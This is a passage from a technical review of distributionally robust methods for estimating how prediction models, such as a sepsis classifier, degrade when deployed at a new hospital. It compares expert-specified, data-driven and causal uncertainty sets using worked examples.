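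The modeller can read μ off a table when there are only two yes-or-no variables, but has to learn μ and η by machine learning when the variables include age and several tests. Flexible learning methods converge slowly and tend to smooth out extremes, so putting their output straight into the formula can bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore split the records into several parts. For each part, they learn μ and η from the other parts, use them to select the worst patients, and apply the formula. They then correct the result by adding the average difference between the selected patients' actual losses and the losses predicted by μ. They prove that the error of this "debiased" estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, even if μ and η converge more slowly than that. Small subsamples remain difficult because the variance grows with 1/α², and because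 the learned μ may smooth over a rare group with high losses, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital (Hospital A) over four years, and 2.1% involved sepsis. They held sepsis, age and gender fixed, let the test orders vary, and evaluated the model on 10,000 patients not used in training.

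Hospital B, in the same network, had patients of similar ages but tested 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. For each subsample size, Subbaswamy and colleagues computed the worst-case accuracy and the share of the subsample that had the test. That share reached 23% at α = 0.39. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the estimated worst case for that subsample size, well within the 95% confidence interval.

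Translating the size into a testing rate is the useful step, because a clinician at Hospital B can look up how often her colleagues order the test but has no reason to know what a 39% subsample is. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the rate, because Subbaswamy and colleagues took it from Hospital B's own records. It also covers only one pair of hospitals, and sepsis was more common at Hospital B (2.8%), a change the set excludes. That difference alone would lower the accuracy of a rule that never diagnoses sepsis from 97.9% to 97.2%, so the change in testing may not explain the whole loss.

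They also describe the worst subsamples in clinical terms. The smaller the subsample, the weaker the correlation between having sepsis and having the test. They conclude that the model will do worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test selectively, and suggest that a warning label could include such findings.

The choice of subsample size also affects how models compare. A second model, trained to be stable when test ordering changes, was more accurate than the first on small subsamples, but the difference was statistically significant only when the subsample was a tenth of the patients or fewer (α ≤ 0.1). That is a reason to prefer the second model only if some hospital's patients resemble the worst tenth of Hospital A's.

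### Shifting the log-odds

Thams and colleagues specify the change in testing directly, by adding a number δ to the log-odds that a doctor tests a given kind of patient. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and subtracting 1 divides them by e. A shift of −1 for the sick lowers their odds of a test from 4 (a probability of 80%) to 1.47 (about 60%). A shift of +1 for the healthy raises their odds from 0.25 (20%) to 0.68 (about 40%).

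The log-odds scale keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and makes changes to them comparable across rare and common events. Thams and colleagues point out that an increase of 10 percentage points may be reasonable for an event with probability 0.6 but implausible for one with probability 0.0001. The change in log-odds that raises 0.6 to 0.7 raises 0.0001 to only about 0.00016. For continuous variables, the modeller shifts other parameters, such as mean age, by a number of standard deviations.

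A shift function specifies which patients get which δ. It can give everyone the same δ, give the sick and the healthy different ones, or make δ depend on age. When δ can be anything from −1 to 1, the crude model's worst error is 0.24 if δ must be the same for everyone and 0.40 if it may differ between the sick and the healthy.

To find the loss after a shift, the modeller can weight each record by the density ratio, as in off-policy evaluation but with test orders instead of treatments. If testing of sick patients falls from 80% to 59.5%, each untested sick patient gets a weight of 0.405/0.2 = 2.02 and each tested one gets 0.595/0.8 = 0.74.

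These weights are mild. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, reweighting stayed close to the truth even for large changes in test ordering, but it became erratic when they shifted the mean age. A large shift in a continuous variable moves the population to where the training data has few records, and those few get enormous weights. Thams and colleagues work out the variance for estimating the mean of a standard normal variable after a shift of δ standard deviations:

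variance of the reweighted estimate = [ exp(δ²) × (1 + 4δ²) − δ² ] / n

This is 12.6/n for a shift of 1 and about 300,000/n for a shift of 3, where n is the number of records. Searching for the worst shift adds further error, because an optimiser tends to pick shifts whose weights happen to exaggerate the loss.

Their alternative is a second-order approximation around the training distribution, which needs no weights:

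loss after the shift ≈ current loss + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ lists all the changes. The vector g measures how fast the loss begins to change as each entry of δ moves away from 0, and the matrix H measures how those rates change. The modeller can estimate both from covariances in the training data. For a uniform change in testing, g is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients of the same age and disease status. If untested patients have higher losses than similar tested ones, g is negative, so less testing raises the loss. In the normal example, the variance at a shift of 3 is only about 350/n. Standard algorithms can quickly find the worst δ up to a given length.

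The approximation is good only for modest shifts. For the crude model, with −1 for the sick and +1 for the healthy, it gives 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.048 = 0.408, close to the exact error of 0.405. With −3 and +3, it gives 1.11, which is impossible for an error rate, while the exact error is 0.83.

### The image experiment

For a larger test, Thams and colleagues used a classifier that predicts gender from a picture of a face. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to make faces with chosen attributes such as baldness, glasses or lipstick. They could then change how common the attributes were, generate new faces, and measure the classifier's true accuracy.

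Eight attributes could change, through 31 log-odds parameters, one of which was for baldness among older women. The length of the whole list of changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, could be at most λ. Thams and colleagues searched for the worst shift with both the approximation and reweighting, on 100 simulated datasets. The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. Its average accuracies after the shifts were as follows.

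| Limit λ | True accuracy, shift found by approximation | Approximation's estimate | Reweighted estimate for the same shift | True accuracy, shift found by reweighting | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

At λ = 2, the approximation found a more damaging shift than reweighting in 96% of runs, and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. Reweighting greatly overestimated the harm from the shifts it found, but was accurate to about 2 percentage points on those the approximation found. The most reliable estimates therefore come from finding the shift with the approximation and evaluating it by reweighting. At λ = 10, however, reweighting found worse shifts than the approximation. Someone who relied on the approximation would have missed them, which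 is more dangerous for a robust bound than overestimating the harm.

No expert could say whether λ should be 2 or 6, but a person can have an opinion about the rates that result. In a typical worst case at λ = 2, the share of older women who are bald rises from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick falls from 92.4% to 86.8%.

### The worst case as a clinician would see it

For the crude model, the different readings of the clinician's statement give these worst cases.

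| Set | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Log-odds change of up to 1, same for everyone | 60% | 8% | 0.24 |
| Log-odds change of up to 1, separate for sick and healthy | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Worst 50% subsample | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Log-odds change of up to 3, separate for sick and healthy | 17% | 83% | 0.83 |
| Worst 20% subsample | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

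The worst 20% subsample contains only the untested sick patients and the tested healthy ones. It describes a hospital whose doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. No clinician would call that plausible, even though 20% sounds like a moderate size. Thams and colleagues raise this objection to the subsample method, using a similar example.

The table suggests that the objection is partly to the size of the shift. A 50% subsample gives almost the same hospital as separate log-odds changes of 1, and log-odds changes of 3 give one nearly as absurd as the 20% subsample. The main advantage of the log-odds method is that the modeller can link the changes in different groups of patients. A hospital that is short of money may test everyone less, but it is unlikely to test the sick less and the healthy more. The subsample method can't express this, because its opponent chooses separately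 within each group. A shift function can also limit the direction of a change. If the clinician is sure that testing will fall, the modeller lets δ range from −1 to 0.

The subsample method's advantage is that it can find weaknesses nobody thought of. For example, it can discover that the model fails when doctors change how they test older women, which a shift function with one δ for everyone would miss. Thams and colleagues themselves call the approaches complementary. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) takes a related approach to decision policies, using a class of causal models as the set.

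Whichever method the modeller uses, the clinician has to judge both the chosen variables and the resulting worst-case distribution. Thams and colleagues describe a hypothetical three-round example in which doctors test about 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and the model's accuracy is 75%. With no limits on the shift, the worst-case accuracy is 16%, at a hospital that tests all healthy patients and no sick ones. The experts reject this, so the modeller limits how differently testing may change for the sick and the healthy. The worst case becomes 50%, at a hospital that tests nobody. The experts object again, so the modeller allows only a uniform change that lowers the testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, and the worst case becomes 69%.

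No real experts took part. Thams and colleagues propose showing experts the worst-case accuracy along with the distribution, but that accuracy rises each time an expert rejects a distribution as unrealistic. Anyone who wants the model approved therefore has a reason to keep rejecting distributions until the accuracy looks acceptable. It would be safer to show the experts the testing rates first and the accuracy only after they have decided whether the distribution is realistic.

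### Asking for numbers that experts know

A clinician can say which variables may change and estimate rates, such as the share of patients a hospital tests, without having to work in log-odds. Thams and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no variable with a uniform shift, every attainable overall rate corresponds to exactly one δ, so a computer can find δ from the rate. If the clinician expects the next hospital to test between 40% and 50% of its patients, for example, δ lies between −0.62 and 0. In the worst case, the hospital tests 68% of the sick and 12% of the healthy, and the crude model's error is 0.22.

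She can't give an answer for a divergence radius. For the subsample set, the radius is ln(1/α), which is 0.69 for a 50% subsample and 1.61 for a 20% subsample. She couldn't tell from the number 1.61 that the set includes a hospital that tests only healthy people. Joint sets are no easier to interpret. Thams and colleagues note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 1.61 contains a distribution on which the classifier is always wrong.

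Some researchers try several sizes for the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) compares α = 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 in a simulation where a minority group grows from 5% of the training data to 20% of the test data. Smaller values improved predictions for the worst-off group, though overall performance was slightly worse at 0.05. An expert who knew the two percentages could have narrowed the choice in advance. The group becomes four times as common, so α has to be 0.25 or less for the set to contain the test distribution.

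*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for diagnosing why a model's performance has changed. The user sets the smallest subgroup of interest and the smallest change in performance that matters. Clinicians can set both, but these thresholds describe what they care about, not how much conditions may change.

The modeller can also start from the decision. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), on replacing survey respondents with language models, examines how large an unobserved shift would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Suppose the hospital would reject the crude model if its error exceeded 0.30. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the error exceeds 0.30 when the gap between their testing rates, which is 60 percentage points in training, falls below 40. The modeller can ask the clinician whether she has ever worked at a hospital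 where the gap was that small. Her answer may settle the decision without anyone choosing the size of a set.

### Events that the data do not contain

Some expert statements cannot be translated, however clear they are. A log-odds shift, like a cap on the density ratio, cannot introduce an event that never occurs in training, because the event's log-odds are minus infinity and adding δ doesn't change them. If the training hospital's doctors never test a particular tenth of their patients, no shift can raise the overall testing rate to 90%, even if the clinician knows of a hospital that tests everybody.

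*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies a related problem in a linear model with training data from several environments. If the data shift in deployment only in directions in which the training environments already differed, the training data determine the worst-case loss. If they shift in new directions, several versions of the model fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case losses. The paper then uses the highest of these losses, which requires assuming how large the unseen shifts can be.

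A clinician may know that the next hospital is about to introduce a new test. Neither the subsample method nor the log-odds method can produce a set that accounts for that test. She would have to supply numbers such as how often the test gives a false result, or the developer would have to collect data at a hospital that already uses the test.

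## The case for drawing the set from data instead

A clinician can name only the changes that occur to her. If she expects older patients at the second hospital but overlooks referrals from the nearby clinic, her age-only set leaves that hospital out. The joint set with a cap of 2 includes the hospital even if nobody thinks of the clinic.

Two modellers who use the same records, method and settings also get the same set, while two clinicians may name different variables. A statistician can prove how often a method produces a set that contains the distribution behind the data, but nobody can prove anything similar about a single forecast.

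Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) showed in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* that using data can also make uncertainty sets much smaller while keeping a similar guarantee. They wrote that earlier proposals relied on prior reasoning and mild assumptions about the unknown distribution, and they added data to those assumptions.

### Sets from hypothesis tests

The distributions that a goodness-of-fit test does not reject form a confidence region. If the test rejects the true distribution in at most 5% of samples, the region contains that distribution in at least 95%.

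Suppose the first hospital has N patients, of whom a share p̂ are old. Pearson's chi-squared test at the 5% level keeps every true share p for which

(p − p̂)² / [p(1 − p)] ≤ 3.84 / N

With 60 old patients among 200, p can range from 24% to 37%. If the error stays at 0.10 among the young and 0.30 among the old, the worst overall error is 0.173. With 6,000 old patients among 20,000, p can be at most 30.6%, and the worst overall error is 0.161.

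Bertsimas and colleagues use such regions to protect decisions about uncertain quantities. Suppose the hospital wants enough beds on 95% of days. For each distribution of demand in the region, the modeller finds the level that demand exceeds on at most 5% of days, and plans for the highest of these levels. The modeller chooses α and ε, and the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the sample, a plan that works for the whole set will work with probability at least 1 − ε in practice.

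The guarantee requires that the records be independent draws from one distribution and that future data come from the same distribution. The modeller must also fix ε before looking at the data, unless the construction covers every level of ε at once. Otherwise, if the modeller tunes ε on the data, the guarantee can hold far less often than stated. Many of the sets also need an assumption in advance, for example that the uncertain quantity can take only certain known values or that its components are independent.

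Neither of the sets above contains the second hospital if 45% of its patients are old, and more records from the first hospital would not help. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways to choose the radius of a ball. A radius that shrinks as the sample grows guards against sampling error, while a fixed radius guards against a real change between training and use. But records from one unchanged hospital cannot show how large the fixed radius should be.

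### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other, counting those that don't move. Making 10% of patients five years older moves the distribution by 0.5 years, and so does making every patient six months older. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

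Unlike a cap on the density ratio, such a ball can include kinds of patients that the data lack. If the oldest patient on record is 90, the ball can still contain a hospital with a few 95-year-olds. But the modeller has to decide how many years of age count as much as one degree of fever, and whether a patient made older in the calculation keeps the same diagnosis. These are medical judgements, even if a programmer makes them by accepting a software package's default settings.

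One way to set the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution in, say, 95% of samples. With n records of d variables, where d is more than 2, the distance between a sample and the true distribution typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/d). With ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many records, so balls with this guarantee are often too large to be useful.

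Many modellers use cross-validation instead. They hold back part of the data, train with several radii on the rest, and keep the radius that gives the best average result on the held-back part. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, criticise both approaches. They see no reason for a 95% confidence level to lead to good decisions, since nobody chose that number with the decision in mind. Cross-validation does take the decision into account, but only through its average performance, so they expect the resulting sets not to be robust enough.

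The second hospital has a further problem, because the held-out records come from the same hospital as the rest. The radius that works best on them therefore suits unchanged conditions. It may also be large enough for an ageing population, but the calculation does not ensure this.

### Sets from past sites and periods

A modeller with records from several hospitals or years can measure how much conditions differ between them. The simplest uncertainty set contains every mixture of those hospitals or years, and the bound on error is the highest error found in any one of them.

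Suppose the developer has tested the model at two more hospitals. At the first, 45% of patients are old, and the errors are the usual 0.10 among the young and 0.30 among the old. At the second, 25% are old, and the errors are 0.12 and 0.40. The total error is 0.19 at both, so it is 0.19 for every mixture of the two. A hospital with the first one's ages and the second one's error rates would have an error of 0.246, so it is not in the set of mixtures. To include it, the modeller has to let the ages and the error rates vary separately, which may well be sensible but relies on a causal claim that data from two hospitals cannot establish.

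If the next hospital is like a random draw from the same pool as the k hospitals where the developer has already tested the model, the chance that the model's error there exceeds its error at every earlier hospital is at most 1/(k + 1). With two earlier hospitals this limit is one in three, and lowering it to 5% takes 19. Testing on another 10,000 patients from the same two hospitals would not lower it. The guarantee also fails if the pool changes, for instance if the earlier sites were all large teaching hospitals and the next one is a small rural one.

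This is the only construction so far whose guarantee covers a changed environment. But it needs many sites, and the guarantee covers only as much change as has already appeared across them.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

A modeller with only one site and no expert might use a joint divergence ball with a fixed radius, which at least contains changes that nobody named. Hu and colleagues prove that this may bring no benefit for classification.

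They measure a classifier by its 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. As with a cap on the density ratio, the opponent does best to give all wrong answers the same extra weight, so the worst case depends only on how many there are. For a ball with Kullback–Leibler radius δ, it is the largest q for which

q ln(q/R) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − R)] ≤ δ

where R is the error rate in training. With δ = 0.5, an error of 0.16 becomes 0.60 and an error of 0.20 becomes 0.66. Until the worst case reaches 1, the classifier with the lower training error always has the lower worst-case error, so minimising one minimises the other, as Mu and colleagues found for policies.

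The number of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly, so in practice training minimises a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Robust training with common surrogates has the same problem. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, it has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data, robust training for a yes-or-no outcome is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper surrogate, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Outliers, such as records with a wrong diagnosis, therefore have more influence on the model, and it gains no protection against a change of hospital.

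Their remedy is to limit the opponent by structure. The user sorts the training data into groups, and the opponent may change only the sizes of the groups. For a common divergence (Pearson's) and a small radius, the worst case is

worst-case error = R + √δ × √[ Σ p(z) (R_z − R)² ]

where p(z) is the share of group z and R_z is the error within it. The second square root measures how unevenly the errors fall across the groups. For the hospital's model, with young and old patients as the groups, it is 0.092. With δ = 0.5 the worst-case error is 0.225. A second model with an error of 0.18 in both age groups has a worst case of 0.18. The joint ball would favour the first model, because its average error is 0.16, while the grouped set favours the second.

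Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models. The table gives error rates, in per cent, for four of those datasets. The worst case is over changes in how common each class is, within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst case | Joint ball: average | Joint ball: worst case | Grouped set: average | Grouped set: worst case |
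|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 | 30.4 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| blood | 22.4 | 62.3 | 26.7 | 53.5 | 33.4 | 36.7 |
| letter | 14.3 | 36.6 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 19.3 | 22.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 39.5 | 30.8 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 39.6 |

On all eight datasets, training on the joint ball gave a higher average error than ordinary training, though the difference was sometimes tiny. The grouped set usually cut the worst case sharply, but on satimage it raised the average error by 7 points and did not improve the worst case. As in the ROPE experiments, the test favours the grouped method, because the worst case in the table is the one it minimises.

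Hu and colleagues say that users should supply the grouping from their knowledge of what may shift, rather than infer it from the data. They suggest grouping by class label, disease subtype, or the time or place where the records originated. Grouping by time or place needs little expertise, and it again produces the set of mixtures of past sites.

### What robustness costs

Hu and colleagues' formula splits the worst case into an average and a sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues show that the same split holds for a wide range of sets, as long as they are small:

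worst-case cost ≈ average cost + g(ε) × S

Here ε is the size of the set, g is an increasing function, and S is the worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the loss initially rises as the set grows from size zero. As the modeller enlarges the set, the best decision moves along a frontier where the average loss rises and the sensitivity falls.

The sensitivity depends on the kind of set. For smooth divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, it is the standard deviation of the cost, and for total variation, it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost. Wasserstein balls control sensitivity to small local changes in the data.

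This also explains why the joint ball fails with 0-1 loss. The standard deviation of a 0-1 loss is √[R(1 − R)], which rises with R as long as R is below one half. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest sensitivity, so the modeller faces no trade-off between the two. With age groups there is a trade-off, because the hospital's first model has the better average but the second has no sensitivity to age. The second has the lower worst case once δ exceeds 0.048, which corresponds to a hospital where 40% of patients are old.

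Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the set from a plot of this frontier, and the kind of set according to which sensitivity is large. They warn that different sets can give opposite advice, such as to order more stock or less. A badly chosen set can even make a decision more sensitive to errors in the model than a decision made without robust methods.

The plot shows an administrator how much average performance she would lose by choosing a more robust model, which neither a confidence level nor ordinary cross-validation shows. To decide whether that loss is acceptable, she still needs to know whether the next hospital could plausibly have more than 40% old patients. The approximation is also least reliable for the large shifts that worry people most, because it describes small departures from the training distribution.

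### What changed in real data

The age groups help only if the error within each group stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested how often the relation between inputs and outcome holds in real tabular data. They used three US census datasets (income, house moves and public health insurance) and two traffic datasets (road accidents and taxi rides). For each dataset, they trained models on one place or year and applied them to another.

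To separate the effect of different inputs from that of a different relation, Liu and colleagues use a method that compares the two places on a shared population, made up mostly of kinds of cases that are common in both. If the second hospital has 45% old patients and an error of 0.40 among them, the shared population has about 37% old patients. Moving from the first hospital's patients to the shared population raises the error from 0.16 to 0.174. Replacing the first hospital's error rates with the second's raises it to 0.211, and moving to the second hospital's patients raises it to 0.235. The middle step, which measures the effect of the changed relation, accounts for 49% of the total increase in error.

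Liu and colleagues picked out six natural shifts to show the range.

| Outcome to predict | Training | Deployment | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| House move | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
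| Severe road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

A changed relation between inputs and outcome caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than 8 points. The paper's introduction gives 80%, and it is unclear whether the 169 pairs it mentions are all the pairs or only those with such a loss. Either figure counts against sets like ROPE's, which let the inputs change and hold the rest fixed. Singh and colleagues' count of shifted features could not have revealed this, because it leaves out the outcome. The result may not carry over to hospitals, since none of the data are medical. Changes over time may also be milder than changes of place, but the paper has only one dataset for checking this.

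The study also gives little support to the standard data-driven sets. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, with 200 settings of each for every pair. The methods that train against a divergence ball did well on some shifts and badly on others, and were very sensitive to their settings. They improved notably when the researchers tuned them on data from the new place. The comparison was somewhat unfair to these methods because they used neural networks, while many of the others used tree ensembles, which tend to do better on tabular data.

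In an August 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extend the work to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. They report that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its tuning matter more than the uncertainty set or its radius. They argue for working inductively, by studying how real distributions have differed before deciding what a robust method should guard against.

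Liu and colleagues give the example of the income model that fails in Puerto Rico. They trained a simple decision tree to find the people for whom the relation between inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs depend on communication, and that Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. When they added a variable for English proficiency from the census database, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable brought no significant improvement when they applied the California model to South Dakota.

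The tree found where the model went wrong, but someone who knew about Puerto Rico had to guess why. The data then confirmed the guess. Liu and colleagues call the example a heuristic illustration. The method also requires some records from the new place, so nobody can use it as it stands for a hospital that has not yet opened.

### Experts for the variables, data for the size

As a compromise, experts could name what may change, and the modeller could estimate from data how much it may change. In Hu and colleagues' version, the user supplies the groups, and the modeller uses cross-validation to estimate both the average error and the sensitivity, then picks a radius that balances them. This avoids Gotoh and colleagues' complaint that cross-validation ignores sensitivity. However, the radius still reflects how much average accuracy the user will give up, not how much the groups will change.

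The modeller can base the uncertainty set on how the named variables have differed between past sites. If the share of old patients at a dozen earlier hospitals ran from 22% to 48%, that range is a better basis for the set than a clinician's guess or a 95% confidence interval from one hospital. The modeller can also use past sites to check whether the range would have contained later hospitals.

The resulting statements fit a kind of set that Bertsimas, Brugman and colleagues study in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with General Uncertainty Structure*. It contains every distribution that has certain known averages and keeps the probabilities of certain events within stated limits. They consider such sets especially natural when the sample is small or an expert can give only coarse summaries, and say that a Wasserstein ball may then be less transparent. For example, a hospital might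 state that between 22% and 48% of patients will be over 65, and between 5% and 15% over 80. The mathematics is the same whether a limit comes from a clinician or from records.

The main restriction is that any two events must either be nested, as "over 80" is within "over 65", or have no cases in common. Earlier exact methods also required nested events not to share a boundary, which rules out many statements about thresholds. The new version allows shared boundaries if linear inequalities define the events. Clinicians often want to set limits on overlapping groups such as "over 65" and "diabetic", but the new version still cannot handle these together, because some patients are both and neither group contains the other.

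In these hybrids, supporters of expert-defined sets and supporters of data-driven sets both make concessions. Singh and colleagues want experts to name the variables but admit that an expert may not know how far those variables will move. Hu and colleagues began with a purely statistical ball but end by asking users for the structure. Even Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus list prior assumptions as an ingredient of their sets, alongside the data and the test.

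Under the usual division of labour, the modeller may still be asking the expert the wrong question. If she names age and the modeller measures how much age has varied, they are assuming that the error among old patients stays at 0.30, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such relations often change. The expert may be more useful if she can name something the hospital does not record, such as which clinic referred each patient. Once the hospital records it, the modeller can check whether the error stays the same among patients of the same age referred by the same clinic.

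## Causal assumptions and what happens when they are wrong

An expert who says that only the patients' ages will change is also making a causal claim that whatever produces the errors within each age group will work the same way at the next hospital. Relying on this claim can protect a model against very large changes if the claim is true, but the training data may not show when it is false.

### Protection against changes of any size

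*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its developers trained it on hospital patients and wanted to use it to decide whom to admit. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death because the hospital was more likely to send asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the data did not record who went there. It would therefore have rated asthmatics as low-risk before anyone had decided to treat them.

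Subbaswamy and colleagues mark every arrow in the causal graph that may change between environments, such as the one from asthma to intensive care. They prove that a prediction is stable if the mechanism that produces the outcome does not change and no association between the inputs and the outcome runs through a marked arrow. If the records had included intensive care, the model could have predicted the risk of death separately for patients with and without it. Those predictions would stay correct however much the admission policy changed.

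Predicting from the direct causes of the outcome is the standard example of this strategy. Suppose the severity of a lung disease, Y, equals a patient's exposure to dust, X, plus random noise with variance 1. A blood marker, S, equals Y plus further random noise with variance 1. Predicting Y from exposure alone gives a mean squared error of 1, while predicting it with the average of X and S gives 0.5.

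If an opponent can change the inputs in any way but cannot change how exposure causes disease, the exposure-based predictor's error stays at 1, because its only error is the random variation in Y. The opponent can also replace the blood marker with random numbers, so every predictor has a worst-case error of at least 1. The exposure-based predictor achieves this minimum. The error of a predictor that uses the marker can grow without limit. For example, if a new laboratory machine adds d to every reading, the error of the average becomes 0.5 + d²/4.

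Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the assumptions behind this result. The data must include every direct cause of the outcome, the mechanism that produces the outcome must stay the same, and deployment may differ from training only through interventions on the inputs. The lung example also assumes that the random variation in Y is unrelated to exposure, which rules out a hidden common cause of the two.

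The protection makes predictions less accurate when conditions change only a little. In the example, the average of X and S predicts better unless the new machine shifts the readings by more than 1.41. Subbaswamy and colleagues find the same trade-off between stability and average performance, and it can be severe. In one of their examples, hospital departments take chest X-rays in different styles and nobody records the department. The only stable prediction from ordinary conditioning is then the overall rate of pneumonia, which is the same for every patient.

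Experiments on genes offer some evidence for the strategy. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) describes attempts to predict one gene's activity from others after researchers had intervened on one of the predictors. When that predictor was strongly correlated with the target gene's activity but didn't cause it, predicting from an invariant subset of genes led to less severe mistakes than pooling all the data. These experiments are close to the situation in the theory because researchers actually intervened on an input.

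### A stable relation that the model never learned

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, the paper that introduced RISe, includes an artificial example in which the causal predictor fails although the causal relation never changes. The outcome depends on its cause through a curve, Y = 0.125X² plus noise, but all the methods fitted straight lines through the origin. The records form two clusters, around X = −4 and X = +4. The negative cluster is smaller in training, and its share grew from 20% to 90% in the test data.

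The causal predictor had a higher error than the other methods, and its error rose as the negative cluster grew. A simplified example shows why. The curve gives Y = 2 at both −4 and +4, so no line through the origin can fit both points. If 80% of the training records are at +4 and the rest are at −4, the best line predicts 1.2 at +4 and −1.2 at −4. Excluding noise, its mean squared error is 2.6 when 20% of the test records are at −4 and 9.3 when 90% are.

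The RISe paper deliberately uses the wrong kind of model, which a plot of the training errors would have revealed. It also tunes every method separately for each test set, which it describes as impossible in practice. But the example shows that the causal guarantee also requires the modeller to be able to learn the true relation from the available data.

They address this by using only distributions in both a causal set and a divergence ball. For the hospital, this gives the age-only set with a cap of 2.

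RISe assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding and that no other variable in the graph causes the variables that shift. Under these assumptions, intervening on age has the same effect as reweighting the records by age, so the modeller can compute the bound from the training data alone. But the computation cannot detect an unrecorded cause, so it gives the same bound whether or not one exists.

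### How the hospital's bound fails silently

Suppose half of the first hospital's old patients are frail, and nobody records frailty. The model misdiagnoses 50% of the frail patients and 10% of the other old patients, so its error among old patients is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30, as before.

At the second hospital, 45% of patients are old and three-quarters of those are frail. The error among old patients is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40. This again brings the total error to 0.235, above the certified bound of 0.22. The expert was right that the patients would be older, and the share of old patients is well within the cap. The model also treats each frail patient as it did before.

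More records from the first hospital would not have revealed the problem. Every old patient at a hospital might have a 30% chance of misdiagnosis, or the frail half might have a 50% chance and the rest 10%. If the records contain only each patient's age and whether the model was right, both cases produce the same distribution of records, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however large the sample. Yet the age-only bound is safe against an influx of frail patients if every old patient has the same risk, but not if frail patients have a higher one. An ageing district, a change in referrals, or someone who wants the model to fail could cause such an influx.

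Recording frailty would not have been enough either. Frail old patients make up 15% of cases at the first hospital and about 34% at the second, 2.25 times the share. With a cap of 2 on the mix of age and frailty, the bound is again 0.22 and fails. With a cap of 3, it is 0.28, the same as the age-only bound with that cap, but the set now contains the second hospital. Recording frailty also lets the second hospital count its frail patients before it adopts the model.

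A hospital that doesn't measure frailty may have a proxy for it. Suppose 80% of frail old patients use a walking frame, compared with 20% of other old patients. At the first hospital, the model's error is 0.42 among old patients with a frame and 0.18 among those without. At the second, 65% of old patients use a frame. If the modeller assumes that the two error rates stay the same, he predicts an error of 0.65 × 0.42 + 0.35 × 0.18 = 0.336 among old patients there. This is closer to the true error of 0.40 than the first hospital's 0.30, but it still misses most of the increase.

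### Do causal predictors do better in new places?

Nastl and Hardt tested how well causal prediction works in practice on 16 tasks, including predicting diabetes, hospital readmission, income and voting. Each dataset covers several domains, so they could train a model in some and test it in another. They sorted the features using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner.

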